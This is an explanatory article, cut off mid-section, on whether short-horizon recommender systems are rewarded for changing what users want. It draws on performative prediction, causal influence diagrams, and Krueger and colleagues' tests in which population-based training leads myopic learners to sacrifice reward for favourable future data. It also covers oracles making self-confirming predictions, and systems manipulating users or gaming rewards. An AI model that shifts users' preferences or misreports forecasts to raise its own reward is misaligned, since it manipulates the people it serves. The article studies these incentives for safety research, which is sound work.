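# Do short-horizon recommender systems have an incentive to change what users want?

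## What does a next-item recommender learn, and what would count as an incentive?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular user will see from a large stock. Such systems fill the YouTube homepage, the Facebook feed and the podcast suggestions on Spotify. In most of them, a model predicts how the user would respond to each item, and the system shows the items with the best predicted responses. People's tastes depend partly on what they see, so a recommender may change the tastes it caters to.

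Public discussion tends to confuse whether a recommender changes what its users want with whether its training rewards it for doing so. A system can shift tastes as a by-product of showing people things, even if its training doesn't reward the shift. It may also never learn to shift tastes, even if its training would reward that. The dispute among researchers is mostly about the reward, particularly in one common kind of system that is trained only on the user's response to the next item.

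### One turn of the cycle

Platforms mostly keep their code private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together a common design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters remove forbidden items. A lightweight model then narrows the remaining items, often millions, to about 500 candidates. A larger model scores each candidate, a re-ranking step adjusts the order, and the top of the list (the "slate") appears on the user's screen. Re-ranking usually adds variety because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a monotonous feed may be more engaging in the short term but make the service worse for the user over time. So even a short-horizon pipeline may contain a correction that engineers added for long-term reasons.

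The score is typically a weighted sum of predicted responses. For user u and item i,

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · P(k | u, i),

where k runs over the things a user can do with an item, such as liking or sharing it, and wₖ is the weight that the platform puts on each. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report scores 0.125. A post with chances of 6%, 3% and 0.1% scores 0.16 and goes above it, though fewer people would like it.

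The social network X (2026) publishes code for its "For You" feed that follows this pattern closely. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then uses the user's engagement history to predict how likely the user is to respond to each post with each of fifteen actions, from a like to a block. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The design also keeps the predictions for each post independent of the other candidates.

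A next-item recommender is a system that scores each candidate item by the user's predicted response and shows the highest-scoring one. The user then responds or scrolls past, and the platform logs the result. The model uses that record when it next scores items for the same user, and engineers later use it to retrain the model for everyone. The cycle starts again with a slightly different model or a slightly different user.

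### What earns credit

The same feed can come from models trained in quite different ways. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish "static" machine learning, contextual bandits and reinforcement learning. A model's incentives depend on which outcomes count in its favour.

Static machine learning here means supervised prediction. The model outputs a probability p that the user will click, and the log records whether they did (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0). Training lowers a penalty such as the log loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over many logged examples. The penalty depends only on accuracy, so correctly predicting that the user will ignore an item reduces it as much as correctly predicting a click. A fixed rule outside the model chooses items by sorting them by score.

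A contextual bandit learns which item to recommend. It observes a context, such as customer data and the time of day (Yan, *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*), then picks an action and learns from the reward that follows. If the reward is a click, the bandit learns to pick the item with the highest expected clicks in that context. It sees responses only to the items it shows, so it must sometimes show an item of uncertain appeal to learn how users respond. Each recommendation is judged only by its own immediate reward. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning, which optimises a whole sequence of interactions with one user.

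Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, a formal model with five parts. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's version for media feeds, the state is mostly a record of recent clicks, the action is an item or bundle of items, and the reward is some measure of engagement. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing what to show given what it knows of the user, that maximises the expected value of

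r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The transition function, which the bandit lacks, lets today's recommendation affect how well tomorrow's will do, and the sum gives the policy credit for that effect. With γ = 0, every term after r₀ vanishes and the learner is myopic. Larger values of γ give later rewards more weight. Maystre and colleagues cite a news recommender with γ = 0.4 and a product recommender with γ = 0.9. A click five recommendations from now counts for about 1% of an immediate click at γ = 0.4 and about 59% at γ = 0.9.

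An algorithm's horizon is how far into the future it gets credit for outcomes, and the algorithm's name does not determine it. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit that optimises a long-term reward, which may take several weeks to arrive in full. Still, short horizons have been the norm. Maystre and colleagues, most of them at Spotify, describe industry algorithms as "almost invariably" tuned to short-term metrics.

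### Preferences, clicks and the system's guess

None of these learners observes what a user wants. In the notation of *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a user at time t has preferences uₜ, a vector that assigns a value to every possible item. The user sees a slate sₜ and chooses an item xₜ from it. The recommender has only the history of slates and choices, so it can only infer uₜ from them. Carroll and colleagues have to assume how preferences lead to choices in order to make that inference.

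The inference can fail in ordinary ways. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both students, but Alice will like an article on federal politics more than Bob will.

A deeper objection is that people's choices may not show what they themselves want. People who deplore outrage online still click on it, for example. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that many users regret the time they spend on platforms, and attribute this regret to the mistaken assumption that what people do shows what they want. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*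 (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are choices among the options a person happens to notice, from considered preferences, which are the choices the person would make with good information, more options and enough self-control.

Preferences, behaviour and the system's estimate of those preferences can each change without the others changing. A feed may narrow because the system's estimate of an unchanged taste has become more certain. Clicks may change because users are shown different items. Most evidence measures only one of the three. A platform's logs record behaviour, and the feed served to a test account reflects the system's estimate. A simulation can track preferences directly, but only because a programmer specified them.

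### When a system changes its own data

Machine-learning theory commonly assumes that examples come from a fixed source that the model does not affect, but recommenders break this assumption daily. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used in snow, its inputs have shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the weather caused it.

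For a recommender, the shift takes two forms. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the service. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which may improve its click predictions even though no reader has changed their mind. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), how a given user responds to a given kind of item. Krueger and colleagues give the example of fake news. Exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate later, which presumably makes the reader more interested in similar stories.

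Concept shift is the form of auto-induced shift closest to preference change, but it can happen without any change in preferences. A user who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on its next videos more often, which changes P(y | x), but the user may simply have learned that the channel exists. Auto-induced shift is also not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, its data change because fewer collisions happen.

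### Present, revealed, pursued

In this literature, "incentive" describes what training rewards. The term does not imply intention, and its definitions do not require the system to have a concept of a user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the word "intentional", but only as a formal label for a system that influences something over which it has an incentive.

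Krueger and colleagues split the notion of an incentive into three, using the example of driving users away. Suppose some types of user are harder to predict than others. A recommender judged on accuracy would do better if those users left. The incentive to drive them away is then *present*, meaning that the behaviour would improve performance, whether or not any learner can discover this.

An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the incentivised behaviour at a rate better than chance. A myopic recommender gets no information about how today's slate affects tomorrow's audience, so the incentive to change what users want may stay hidden from it. Suppose engineers train twenty copies of that recommender in parallel and periodically replace the worst performers with duplicates of the best. This selection is an outer loop, a procedure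 that picks or tunes whole models by their results. Those results depend on what happened to the audience, so the outer loop can reveal the incentive even though each copy is as myopic as before.

The recommender *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the material that drives the difficult users away. It may not do so, because working out which material would have that effect is too hard, or because simply predicting better would improve its score more. Not seeing the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, because the learner may have been too small or trained too briefly.

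The same distinctions apply to tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2022) note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content caters to them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. Wherever that holds, there is an incentive to move users towards those tastes. Hiding that incentive does not protect users' existing tastes because, as Krueger and colleagues stress, having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A recommender can still cause a side-effect shift, a change in preferences that nothing in its training steered it towards.

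### Russell's claim and the reply

The best-known version of the worry comes from Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the passage at length. Russell writes that content-selection algorithms are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He argues that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they like.

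A recommender can get more clicks from a more predictable user, even if the user's average interest in items is the same. Suppose one user would click on any item with probability 0.5, while another would click with probability 0.9 on half of all items and 0.1 on the rest. No ranking can raise the first user's click rate above 0.5, but a ranker that can identify the items the second user prefers can reach 0.9 by showing only those. Russell adds the empirical premise that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on, and concludes that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to raise its own reward.

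According to the post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but existing ones probably don't. Changing people is hard, and any gain would be small compared with the noise in the data and the easier gains from serving users' existing tastes. This argument is about whether systems *pursue* the incentive.

A more basic reply is that turning the 0.5 user into the 0.9 user leads to more clicks later, but a ranker trained only on the response to the current item gets no credit for them. Its training therefore doesn't favour the item that would cause the change. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but hidden. If the reply is right, Russell's conclusion holds for long-horizon reinforcement learning but not for the click-maximisers the passage describes.

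Kasirzadeh and Evans read Russell as talking about reinforcement learning, which would resolve much of the disagreement, but the wording of his book is broader. His later paper with Carroll and colleagues (2022) is more careful. It describes recommenders as traditionally myopic and attributes the direct incentive to manipulate to long-horizon systems, while warning that myopic ones can also influence users in undesirable ways.

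Specialists disagree about whether a short horizon is enough to prevent incentives for influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, found earlier authors on both sides. Some recommend a short horizon as a way to avoid these incentives, and others give examples where the incentives arise with a horizon of a single step.

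Whether a short-horizon recommender has an incentive to influence users depends partly on how "incentive" is defined. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say a system has one whenever every optimal policy makes the user's evaluations develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Their example is clickbait, which a myopic system will always choose because it wins the immediate click, and which leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. The system therefore meets their definition even at the shortest possible horizon. Under Krueger and colleagues' definition, it has an incentive to show clickbait but not to disillusion users, because the disillusionment brings it no reward and lowers its later rewards.

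## Why would short-horizon training remove the incentive?

Suppose a service has only two kinds of item, A and B, and a user's taste depends on which kind the service recommended last. The table gives the probability that the user clicks.

| Last recommendation | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The user has just seen an A. A myopic system with this information compares 0.5 expected clicks for A with 0.4 for B and recommends another A. The user's taste stays the same, so the system makes the same choice every time. Ten recommendations of A bring 5.0 expected clicks. Ten of B would have brought 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for each of the other nine, or 7.6 in total. The myopic system never recommends B because the first B brings fewer expected clicks than another A, and the system gets no credit for later clicks.

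A system with a discount factor γ above zero does get some credit for later clicks. Switching to B lowers its expected clicks by 0.1 now and raises them by 0.3 at every later step, since the user will then click with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The discounted later gains add up to 0.3(γ + γ² + γ³ + …), or 0.3γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 0.1 once γ is above 0.25. This threshold is low enough that the γ of 0.4 Maystre and colleagues cite for a news recommender would exceed it.

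The reply to Russell generalises this example. The user's taste may still change under a myopic system. If the chance of a click on B after an A were 0.6 rather than 0.4, the system would recommend B at once and the user's taste would follow, but the system would have chosen B only for the immediate click.

### The term that training leaves out

Most ranking models learn from logs of past responses and make no recommendations during training. For these models, the argument relies on calculus. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over examples z. For a recommender, an example is a user, an item and the user's response. The textbook method assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution D.

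Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about, and they list recommendations among their examples, because recommendations shape preferences and therefore consumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of examples that arises once a model with parameters θ is in service. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those examples:

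PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ enters twice, through the loss and through the data, so the product rule splits the gradient in two:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇log pθ(z)],

where pθ(z) is the probability of example z under D(θ). The left-hand part might be called the fitting term and the right-hand part the influence term. A step that lowers the loss through the fitting term gives better predictions for the users the service already has. A step that lowers it through the influence term makes hard examples rarer and easy ones more common, by changing who the users are or what they like.

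Ordinary training computes only the fitting term of the gradient, because the training code treats logged examples as constants. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) identifies this partial gradient as the one that standard repeated gradient descent follows. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) makes the same point about periodic retraining, which leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how the data will react to the model.

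The partial and the full gradient lead to different models. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each rival judged on the data that the rival itself would bring about. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, with every rival judged on those same data. In symbols, the optimal θ* and the stable θ° satisfy

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

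θ° = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ°).

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic fits a film service that displays how likely a user is to enjoy a film. Suppose a fan of the genre has a 60% chance of enjoying it, and each percentage point of the displayed forecast above 50% adds a quarter of a point to that chance. A model trained before the launch forecasts 60%. Fans who see that number enjoy the film 62.5% of the time, so retraining raises the forecast to 62.5%, which raises enjoyment slightly again. The process settles at the stable model, which forecasts about 63.3% and matches how often fans then enjoy the film.

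If squared error is the loss, the optimal model displays 70% to fans who then enjoy the film 65% of the time. The forecast is five points too high, but displaying it moves the outcome further from fifty-fifty and so makes it easier to predict. The expected error is therefore slightly lower than at 63.3% (0.230 against 0.232). Retraining never reaches this model, because the fitting term is zero at 63.3%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, describe the general pattern, in which a predictor that optimises its own influence may misreport its best estimate, even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty when predictions have no influence.

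Retraining can make a model's performance steadily worse, which is good evidence that it doesn't exploit influence. Miller and colleagues construct such a case. In a version with simple numbers, the loss is ½θ² − θz and the model's influence sets z = 0.75θ. Given z, the best-fitting parameter is θ = z, so successive retrainings take θ from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56 and so on towards 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so it rises from −0.25 towards 0, its highest possible value. A learner that followed the full gradient would instead move θ away from 0 and lower the risk.

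A training method has to be designed to recover the influence term. The algorithm of Izzo and colleagues deploys a series of models, records how the data changed between them and adds an estimate of the missing term to each update. It also needs to know the general shape of the data distribution in advance. Miller and colleagues deploy randomly chosen models to learn how the data change in response, then use what they learned to optimise the model. An ordinary click log doesn't contain this information, because it doesn't record how the same users would have changed under a different model.

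When a model has little influence on its data, it matters little whether training accounts for that influence. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses, all stable and optimal models lie close together if the data barely react to the model. In a simulated regression by Miller and colleagues, ordinary gradient training came close to the optimum when the reaction was weak but made no progress when it was ten thousand times stronger.

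The theorems on where retraining ends up cover fewer cases than the argument about incentives. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data don't react too sharply to changes in the model. A review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), extends the reasoning to small gradient steps: under similar conditions, the shifting data bias each step but never turn it away from the stable point. Without such conditions, retraining may swing back and forth forever, as in an example by Izzo and colleagues. Deep networks don't have strongly convex losses, so these guarantees don't directly apply to them, but their updates still lack the influence term.

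### Is there a path from preferences to reward?

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment in the basic performative framework reacts to each model as though it were the first one ever deployed. Real users' reactions depend on their history, so a recommendation this week may affect their clicks next month. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to represent that order of events.

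Such a diagram consists of nodes and arrows, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Some nodes are special: the system's decision, and the rewards it gets. For a single recommendation, the user's current preferences and the recommendation both have arrows to the click. Current preferences also affect the click history, which the system sees when it decides. Finally, the recommendation affects the user's later preferences. The click is the only reward, and no arrow leaves later preferences:

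recommendation → click (reward)

recommendation → later preferences

For a system with a longer horizon, the next click is also a reward, and it depends on what the user likes by then:

recommendation → later preferences → next click (reward)

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Imagine that the system makes its best recommendation, but that the user's later preferences turn out as if it had made a different one, with nothing else altered directly. If that substitution would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on later preferences. More formally, the condition for a variable X is

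E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value that X would take under some alternative decision d.

Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of probabilities for a diagram creates this incentive on X if and only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to a reward. The theorem covers a single decision, so Farquhar and colleagues handle a sequence by fixing the policy the system will follow later, which leaves only the current decision open. Setting γ = 0 deletes the later rewards from the diagram, along with every path to them.

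The definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushed later preferences in the same direction, there would be no instrumental control incentive if those preferences didn't affect reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) derives the same path condition from a formal definition of intention: an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Under these definitions, a one-step recommender may change what people like, but it can't do so intentionally.

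A path also doesn't guarantee that the system will act on the incentive. Suppose that the A/B system has γ = 0.1. Later clicks then have some value, and the system would gain if a user moved to B without any loss of clicks, so it meets the definition. But the best policy still recommends A, because switching the user to B would lose 0.1 clicks and gain only 0.03 after discounting. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram alone doesn't show which incentives are stronger.

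### Influence before the click

Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender contains a path through the user's opinions, even though it has only one decision, the choice of a series of posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. Posts that stir strong emotions may make the user's clicks easier to predict, and so raise the click rate. The incentive therefore depends on how much the system decides at once. A system that picks a whole slate or session, and gets credit for every click in it, can benefit from influencing the user within a single step, even at γ = 0.

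One proposal is to reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would come from a separate model of the user's original preferences, which must leave out the effect of posts the user read earlier in the series. That model could, for example, be trained to predict how many clicks each post would get on its own.

A single item can also sway a user. Suppose item A comes with a choice of thumbnails, and a lurid one raises the chance of a click from 0.5 to 0.6 by arousing a curiosity the user didn't have before. The click follows within seconds and earns full credit, so a myopic system picks the lurid thumbnail. The user's preferences return to what they were if the curiosity fades, but if it lasts, the system has changed what the user likes through an influence that was rewarded. A system with a zero discount factor therefore still has an incentive to influence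 users, but only in ways that increase its immediate reward.

The film forecast also influences people within a single step, through anchoring, where a number that people see pulls their own judgement towards it. Supervised retraining settles on the honest 63.3%, but Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this depends on how the learner computes its updates. A policy-gradient method, which tries different outputs and reinforces those that score well, would follow the full gradient towards the exaggerated 70%. Q-learning would also reach 70% if it estimated the average score of each possible forecast and picked the best. Neither method needs to look beyond the current step. So a supervised predictor and a bandit can both have a discount factor of zero but differ in whether training rewards them for influencing the user within that step.

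A next-item recommender's supervised predictor isn't rewarded for arousing curiosity, but it correctly learns that the lurid thumbnail gets a click 60% of the time. The sorting rule then puts that thumbnail on top, so the recommender as a whole makes the same choice a bandit would. Within the step, the missing influence term keeps the predictor from distorting its forecasts to influence the user, but it doesn't restrict how the system uses those forecasts. The sorting rule adds no new incentive to cause effects after the step, because its scores contain only predicted responses to the current item.

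### Predictable users and eager users

Russell and Everitt et al. both treat making users more predictable as a way to get more clicks. It often is, but a learner rewarded for accurate predictions would gain from users who predictably never click, and a learner rewarded for clicks would not.

If a model correctly predicts that a user will click with probability p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A user who clicks on 2% of what appears is therefore as easy to predict as one who clicks on 98%, though a system trained to maximise clicks would score much higher with the second.

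In the A/B example, accuracy and clicks happen to favor the same choice. Moving the user to B lowers the expected error per recommendation from 0.25 to 0.16 and raises the click rate from 0.5 to 0.8. If the 0.8 in the table were 0.1 instead, a user who had just seen a B would be bored with B. Over ten recommendations, always showing B would then yield 1.3 expected clicks, compared with 5.0 for always showing A, but it would lower the total expected squared error from 2.5 to 1.05. A system with a long horizon would bore the user if it were rewarded for accuracy and keep showing A if it were rewarded for clicks.

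Miller and colleagues give an extreme case of this. The outcome varies randomly around the model's prediction, and it varies more when the prediction is higher. The optimal model predicts zero, which makes the outcome zero every time. Under the same conditions, a model forecasting viewing time would do best by predicting that nobody watches anything.

A next-item recommender trains its predictor for accuracy but ranks items by predicted clicks, so findings about models rewarded for accuracy may not apply to models rewarded for clicks. Even if a model selected for accuracy drives its audience towards a single type of user, one that maximises clicks might drive them in a different direction, or not at all.

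### Predictions that make themselves true

Training may have several stable models it could settle on, each accurate partly because its forecasts influence the outcomes. Suppose that a platform displays videos more prominently when their predicted click rates are high. If the model predicts 10% for a video, the video appears low on the page and 10% of viewers click on it. If the model had predicted 30%, the video would have appeared at the top and 30% would have clicked, so either forecast would be accurate. Treutlein and Hudson show that if a learner doesn't account for its influence on outcomes, its equilibria are exactly these self-consistent forecasts. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and on details of the training procedure, because nothing in training favours the one that would score best.

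In 2019, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated whether supervised training can rule out self-confirming predictions by oracles, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that it can if the labels are independent of the oracle. The oracle's answer has to stay hidden until a simple program compares it with the label, so that the answer can't affect the label.

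Recommenders can't meet that condition in normal use, because the label is the response of a person who saw the recommendation and whose tastes may already reflect months of earlier ones. Dai's argument therefore doesn't rule out self-confirming predictions by recommenders. They still have the weaker property that Treutlein and Hudson describe, which is that training may produce a self-confirming forecast but doesn't select one for its effects.

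In reply to Dai, Alex Turner objected that the physical machine that computes the loss isn't causally isolated from the oracle. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for tampering with that machine. A commenter called Ofer then proposed a learning algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode (one round of training) and leaves them unchanged whenever it succeeds. If run for long enough, this algorithm should produce a model that acts to make itself succeed in future episodes, even though the algorithm only checks the current one.

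Dai replied that gradient descent works differently, because its updates move away from parameters that raise the current loss, even if they would lower the loss later. Ofer agreed, but thought that the worry still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole models. This matters for recommenders because it means the protection comes from the update rule, so short episodes aren't enough if the algorithm selects among whole models.

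Evan Hubinger raised a different doubt, that training might produce a system that pursues results beyond the current episode, even though nothing rewards this, because such systems are simpler or easier to find. Dai thought this unlikely under gradient descent, which would keep adjusting a far-sighted model until it was myopic, but Hubinger disagreed. Dai also added a note to the original post reporting a change of mind about the claim that supervised training is enough. Hubinger's doubt applies more naturally to general-purpose agents than to a network that outputs a few click probabilities per post.

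### What the argument needs

The argument can fail when a system observes only part of the user's state, as real systems often do. The A/B system could observe which item the user had last seen. Suppose instead that past recommendations were chosen by coin toss and that the log doesn't record their order. Half of each item's appearances then came after an A and half after a B, so the average click rates are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. A myopic system that learns from these averages recommends B to everyone, including a user who has just seen an A and would be more likely to click on another A. This is the far-sighted choice, even though the system's training gives no credit for future rewards. Krueger and colleagues observed a failure of this general kind in some learners with γ = 0.

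The label must also cover only the response to the current item. If it also included the next click, and the service repeated its choice, A would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and B would score 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A supervised model trained on that label would favour B, even without reinforcement learning.

Finally, short-horizon training removes the incentive only if nobody chooses between models by their later results. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training settings can bring the influence term back if it judges each candidate by its loss over a whole episode. An engineer can also bring it back by running two versions of the service for ten recommendations per user, one that always shows A and one that always shows B, and keeping the version with more clicks.

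## Can a learner trained only on the next response still pick up the incentive?

Automated training tools can also select models by their later results, without any engineer deciding to look past the next response. In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised this possibility for meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. Krueger and colleagues tested it in their 2020 paper with "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a program.

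In each unit test, a learner can improve its performance either by doing the task as intended or by accepting a worse result now to make its future data more favourable. A learner that does the second fails the test. The tasks are deliberately trivial, so that a learner that can pick up the incentive almost certainly will.

### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with no inputs. The environment draws y₂ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The value of y₁ depends on a hidden state s. If s = 1, y₁ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², and if s = 0, it is exactly 0. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction at any single step is 0 for both numbers. However, predicting more than 0.5 for y₂ sets s to 0 at the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable.

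Raising the prediction for y₂ from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on y₂ but removes σ² from the error on y₁ one step later. A learner that minimised total error over time would therefore make the false prediction whenever σ² was above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent follows only the fitting term, which pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards 0 from any starting value.

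### A game against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the other player is the learner one step earlier. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
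|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. Cooperation is worthwhile with any discount factor γ above 0.5. The learner in the test has γ = 0, so it should defect, and cooperation counts as failure. Cooperating is like recommending the first B in the A/B example, which slightly lowers the current reward and brings a benefit only later.

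The learner doesn't receive its previous move as input. Its policy is a single number, θ, which a formula converts into a probability of defecting. It learns with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it.

Without an outer loop, learners almost never failed either test. The mathematics of REINFORCE explains why. If the learner cooperated last time, its current reward is one point higher whichever move it makes now. Averaged over many steps, that bonus pushes the learner equally towards cooperating and defecting, so it cancels out and leaves only the half-point advantage of defecting.

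Training need not reinforce a habit just because it earns more reward in the long run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a similar game to explain why in *Two concepts of an "episode"*. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, whatever unit the designers decide to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the span over which training penalises a model for failing to optimise. With a plain policy gradient, the two can coincide even if a model could sacrifice reward today for more tomorrow. Carlsmith writes in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that an update made in a good episode doesn't reinforce the policy that led to that episode.

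Some later safety work relies on this property. *MONA* (2025) proposes training agents only on the reward for their next action, so that they don't learn multi-step ways of gaming their reward.

### What population-based training adds

Neural networks have settings that ordinary training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters, and finding good ones can take many training runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to find them within a single run. The version that Krueger and colleagues used works as follows:

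1. Several learners train in parallel for T steps, each with its own hyperparameters and its own copy of the environment.
2. The algorithm ranks them by performance. In the unit tests, performance meant the result on the last of the T steps.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
4. It changes every learner's hyperparameters slightly at random, and training resumes.

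Most methods of tuning hyperparameters affect a model's behaviour only indirectly, through settings such as the learning rate. Population-based training also copies models' parameters, so it selects directly among learned behaviours many times in one run.

With population-based training, learners often failed both tests, although the loss, the rewards and γ were the same as before. They failed more often with larger populations and more frequent selection. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma.

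They had expected both effects. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates often from the start, which selection can copy. The starting values of θ come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so about 2% of learners begin by cooperating more than 88% of the time. A population of 1,000 would contain about 23 such learners, but only about one in five populations of ten would contain any. Shorter intervals let selection act more often and leave the inner training less time between rounds to turn cooperators back into defectors.

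Krueger and colleagues could mostly prevent these failures by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another.

### Selection on a single step

The effect of short intervals is puzzling if population-based training works only by extending the learner's horizon. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out, a longer horizon can make influence worth an immediate loss of reward. Longer intervals should therefore produce more cooperation. Yet learners also failed at T = 1, when selection happened after every step and was based only on that step's reward.

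Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that always cooperate and so receive 0 each. Suppose that one of them, A₁, switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, the best result, so the algorithm copies it over another learner, A₂. At the next step, A₂ defects for the first time and gets 1/2, but A₁ defects for the second time and gets −1/2. The algorithm therefore copies A₂ over A₁, which leaves both defecting. One step later, both get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0, so the algorithm starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

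No learner gets credit for the effect of its move on the next reward. The selection favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, which put it in a state where it can receive a higher reward. Krueger and colleagues therefore proposed that population-based training reveals the incentive both by selecting over a longer time span and by exploiting this correlation between a learner's current policy and its current state.

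To test whether a longer time span could be enough, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the sum of the last T rewards. Learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1. So an outer loop that sums rewards over several steps can undo the inner learner's myopia, even without copying the best performers.

Population-based training isn't far-sighted in general, and Jaderberg and colleagues call it "inherently greedy". *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that this greediness can harm performance later in training, because the method tends to lower the learning rate too early. In the unit tests, it favoured the far-sighted behaviour because that behaviour also went with a better result at the moment of selection.

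### Correlation without an outer loop

To check that correlation could also be enough, Krueger and colleagues dropped the outer loop and used Q-learning with γ = 0. This algorithm keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. It usually takes the action with the higher average, but explores with probability 0.1.

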